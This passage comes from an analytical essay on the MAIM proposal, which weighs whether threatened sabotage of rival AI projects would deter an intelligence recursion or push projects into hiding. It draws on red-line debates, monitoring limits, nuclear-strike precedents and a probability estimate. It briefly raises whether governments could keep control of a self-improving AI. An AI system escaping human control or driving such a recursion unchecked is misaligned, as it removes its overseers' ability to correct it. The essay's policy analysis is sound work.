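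China might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. Beijing would have little reason to sabotage research it hoped to copy. Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although they worry that American policy could provoke it into doing so.

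The evidence for a faster change has become harder to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents could be badly wrong about something nobody has observed, but a government planning for its survival can't assume they are, even though faster research would still run into Fearon's problem of factories and organizations.

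The danger of an attack may be greatest if AI improves at an intermediate speed. If it improves slowly, followers can keep up and no lead becomes decisive. If it jumps ahead in a few days, rivals may not notice until it's too late to attack. Delaney thinks a sudden jump would be surprising given how steadily AI has improved so far, and that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. China could use that time to negotiate an arrangement or to attack.

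Outsiders can track some of the quantities that matter. If rivals keep taking less time to match each leading model, a permanent winner becomes less plausible. A lead that grew for a year after AI took over most AI research would make one more plausible. The time it takes to turn a new AI capability into a weapon that troops can use matters at least as much, and current wars may provide some examples. If new systems keep taking years to reach soldiers, trailing countries will have time to respond without attacking.

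Leaders' beliefs are harder to observe, but their spending gives some clues. A government that expected defeat in the AI race to be fatal would probably hurry to hide its missiles, improve its submarines and prepare to disable foreign AI projects. One that saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth would put most of its money into companies, power plants and chips. A rival's response to an offer to share control of a major AI project would reveal more. If the rival accepted and then reduced its preparations for sabotage, even though the data centers were as exposed as before, fear of losing the prize must have been a large part of the problem.

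## Whether the threat of sabotage stops AI projects or drives them into hiding

A government whose AI project is threatened with sabotage can stop the work, hide it, or hurry to finish. MAIM keeps the peace only if governments in this position mostly stop. Several critics argued in 2025 that they wouldn't.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. A rival must be unable to do what other states fear without crossing the line, and those states must be able to detect the crossing and say clearly where the line is. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain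 from crossing the line, and the threatened government must respond to such harms and gains.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that made MAD work during the Cold War. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether governments could keep control of the AI itself.

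Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention and not retaliation, which answers the points about attribution and surviving forces. But a preventive threat still needs a red line, a way to see when a rival crosses it, and a rival that knows about the threat.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line, and they write that a rival that crossed it would clearly justify sabotage.

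Abecassis thinks this line comes much too late. A company may already use AI to write most of its software, which nobody considers an act of war, and the step from there to automated research could be short. The company could also take that step gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. If AI did half of its research one year and two-thirds the next, no single month would give a rival a good reason to attack. A developer might even approach the line by accident, because training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and often improve its abilities after the main training run.

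Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat does not need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has told Russia exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot.

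Both of these vague threats work, but everyone knows roughly what the forbidden acts look like. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is clearly near the line, but it is much less clear whether a company whose AI does 80 percent of its research is near it, and competition gives the company a reason to assume that it isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as poorly defined as "AGI" would not work. They expect governments to clarify the line by talking or, if that fails, by using mild sabotage as a warning.

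The line also has to leave rivals enough time to act. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that rivals must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose spies need two months to notice a recursion, politicians two months to decide, and hackers one month to disable the site. The rivals then need five months in total, so they succeed if the recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence but fail if it takes three.

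Nobody has observed an intelligence recursion, so Abecassis's fear that it would be too fast for governments to respond to and Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years are both guesses. Even on the slower estimate, governments would have about as long to make a decision that could start a war as they usually take to settle a budget. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block an attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to develop AI faster.

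Abecassis would move the red line to an earlier step that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. This would give rivals years to respond. But it would also forbid what the world's richest companies are openly doing, and he admits it would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines once inspections make them enforceable.

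### How well rivals can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centers to detect progress. Progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and better ways to learn from data, none of which shows up in a satellite image. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

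Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden spurts and be spread among many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. He thinks spying is easier for China because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches for spies. American agencies get some help, though, from Chinese companies that release their models openly.

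A government monitoring a rival might see it buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage it by mistake, or might miss a breakthrough until it is too late. Mistaken sabotage could be common even if the spies are good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival has begun a recursion. The intelligence agency would detect a real one 90 percent of the time and would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. When it reports a recursion, the chance that one is under way is only about 27 percent. False alarms will usually outnumber real ones when a government is watching for something rare.

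Some uncertainty about rivals' progress would exist without MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. Companies that want investors, for example, have reason to exaggerate their progress. The threat of sabotage can add to the uncertainty by giving companies that expect it a reason to understate their progress. Arnold expects threatened states to do this through secrecy and disinformation, and he thinks it would be rational. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals seeing each other's work.

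Inspections could solve this, and MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis sees this as circular, because a state has to threaten sabotage to get inspections but can't make a convincing threat without the information that inspections would provide. It could instead threaten something easier to see, such as ordinary data centers, but the target would probably regard that as blackmail. Spying also provides some initial information, though probably more to Beijing than to Washington.

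Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how a similar bargain failed in 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the inspectors needed to settle the question could also have spied. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same trouble with AI, because anything that reassures a rival may also reveal something valuable. He also thinks a leader in AI that expects a large and lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably say this is why the leader has to face a threat of sabotage.

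### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be believable, because the country making it would have to fear escalation. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. An attack would also break a strong norm, since most governments see training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage.

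Hendrycks and Khoja expect this norm to change. They argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, that sabotaging it would be self-defense, and that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right in the long run, but people accepted MAD only after seeing what nuclear weapons could do, and states would have to sabotage an AI project before any such demonstration. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already fairly normal, so the lower steps of the escalation ladder are more credible than the upper ones.

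Covert sabotage may not remain an option. Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could keep sabotaging a project, since each attack uses up a method and the victim learns to defend itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that an important AI project would have much better security than today's companies and could use its own AIs to find and fix security flaws. If that made covert sabotage impossible, only missiles would be left. They consider that situation dangerously unstable, because a government might fire at a data center in the mistaken belief that it housed a secret project.

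A threatened country could deliberately hide its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its projects and make it difficult for China to tell how advanced they were. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. They published it about a month after the MAIM proposal appeared, so hiding was one of the first responses analysts thought of.

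### Whether stopping is better than being hit

A believable threat of sabotage can still fail if, as Rehman and colleagues argued, a government loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival destroy it. The argument is strongest if halting means giving up everything, but under MAIM a government could avoid recursion and keep its ordinary AI industry. Suppose a site runs commercial services worth 50 and could also attempt a recursion worth 100. If sabotage would destroy both, the attempt makes sense only if the chance of sabotage is below two in three. If the recursion takes place at a separate site, the commercial services are safe, and the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage is almost certain, ignoring the cost of the second site.

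MAIM's supporters want dangerous projects kept apart from ordinary services so that an attack does less harm and is less likely to lead to war. On these invented figures, the separation also removes most of the reason to obey the threat. To replace that incentive, they would have to threaten other assets, which Abecassis warns carries a much higher risk of escalation.

Abecassis also thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it, and that a delay is too little to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. In the tabletop exercises he describes, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the results also depend on how well the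 games' designers assume sabotage works.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on one huge data center, so it would continue while the threat held back the largest projects. Eventually a developer could do in a modest building what had once required a visible campus.

Hendrycks and Khoja would settle for slowing a determined rival. Continual slowing could be enough if the purpose is to gain a few years for negotiation. But it would be a poor basis for lasting peace, because each side would be under constant attack and would have good reason to look for a place the attacks couldn't reach.

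### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney tried to put a number on the whole argument. He divided it into three premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

- China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent).
- China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (about 60 percent).
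- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 17% |
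| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so his own figures put the chance of such a delay at 42 percent, whatever the United States does afterward. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States then gives way. The other 17 percent is the chance that the United States keeps going after a serious attack, which is probably the most dangerous outcome in the table.

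The estimate also leaves out the outcome deterrence is meant to produce. If fear of sabotage kept the United States from starting a dangerous project, China would have no need to attack, and the second premise would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney mentions that Washington might choose not to race for this reason, but he does not count that as a success in his three numbers.

All three numbers are one researcher's judgment. He bases the first partly on his expectation that China will follow AI more closely in the coming years, though he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods can lead to superintelligence. The result would fall to 15 percent if each probability were 10 points lower and rise to 39 percent if each were 10 points higher. The premises also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States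 to fight back. The estimate is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks MAIM is likely to work has to be fairly confident of all three premises.

### What happened to threatened nuclear programs

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies differed sharply, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

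Most attacks on nuclear programs took place during wars. The Allies sabotaged and bombed the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. In peacetime, governments that considered an attack usually decided against it. The United States decided against attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, as did the Soviet Union with China in 1969. China and North Korea both went on to build nuclear arsenals. The peacetime record supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether states carry out such threats, particularly since almost none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

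Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm commitment to building a weapon before the raid and began a determined secret program after it. Iraqi scientists recalled that the staff grew from several hundred to about 7,000. The program also switched from a reactor, which French engineers and international inspectors could visit, to enriching uranium at hidden sites. When the United States began bombing Iraq in 1991, its target list had two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

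Saddam Hussein might have expanded the program anyway, since he was at war with Iran and wanted to dominate the region. Syria, by contrast, is not known to have tried to build another reactor after Israel destroyed its suspected one in 2007. The two cases suggest that an attack can push a program into hiding if the government has the money, the scientists and the will to start again, as the leading AI powers do.

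Iran moved both to hide and to speed up its nuclear program within months of repeated sabotage. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In April 2021, days after saboteurs cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges, Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. But Iran had also accepted strict limits and inspections in the 2015 nuclear agreement, after years of sanctions, cyberattacks and threats of bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly cite that agreement as a case of pressure leading to verification. It took more than a decade to reach, required large economic rewards, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2018.

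In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment from American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was probably closer to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors. Before the attack it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and in November the inspectors still could not verify where it was. Satellite images showed work continuing at the mountain site near Natanz. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so it is hard to say how much of any later delay came from the 2025 strikes. Those strikes clearly destroyed a lot of equipment, but afterward outsiders knew less about what remained.

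### How AI projects differ

A uranium enrichment plant earns very little money, whereas a large AI site can bring in billions of dollars a year. The AI site's owner has more to lose from an attack, which should make the threat more effective. But the commercial value also makes a project easier to hide, because a company can give an innocent reason for owning almost any number of chips. Giving up AI would also be much harder for a government than giving up a reactor would have been for Iraq.

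Large data centers are easier to find than centrifuges, but it is harder to tell what goes on inside them. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and wipe surfaces for telltale particles, but computation leaves no such residue. A state could therefore hide a dangerous AI project in a known data center by running it among thousands of ordinary computing jobs.

The shorter timescale may matter most. Iraq's secret program ran for a decade before the 1991 war, and Iran's enemies had more than twenty years to sabotage, negotiate, bomb and try again. If a recursion takes a year, a rival may get one or two chances. A six-month delay would then make far more difference than it did against Iran, but a project that went into hiding after the first attack might finish before anyone found it again.

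### Restraint, concealment and haste since 2025

If the threat of sabotage were restraining AI projects, a government might cancel or shrink one soon after a rival's warning, or admit inspectors to show that its AIs were not doing research on their own. A pause after bad results in a company's own safety tests would not be evidence of this, because the company would have paused without a foreign threat. Signs of concealment would include unexplained underground construction, chip purchases through front companies, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. A sign that the threat was causing haste would be a project skipping tests or rushing construction because an attack seemed likely.

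No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that a foreign threat of sabotage made the United States or China hold back an AI project. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr answers that neither country thinks in MAIM's terms. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model.

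In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few signs of a secret race. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models' weights. Since then, American companies have continued to build ever larger sites openly, which suggests they don't expect China to attack them. AI development has been hasty, but commercial rivalry and the desire to beat China are enough to explain that without any fear of sabotage.

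The United Arab Emirates is the closest example of a country responding to a threat of sabotage. After Iran's attacks in the Gulf, the Emirati government began considering underground and dispersed facilities for its AI project, but it did not abandon the project. Iran had not demanded that it stop, so the example shows how a host country reacts to the danger of war and leaves open how it would react to such a demand.

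Export controls may be the better test, since they are the one serious form of interference with a rival's AI that a government has openly used. When the United States restricted China's supply of chips, China kept developing AI. It backed its own chipmakers, its companies found ways to train good models with less computing power, and smugglers supplied many of the chips it could not buy openly. The controls have slowed China's AI industry and kept it well behind, but they have also driven part of it into hiding and made the country's total compute much harder to measure. Sabotage would be more frightening than a trade restriction and might get a different response.
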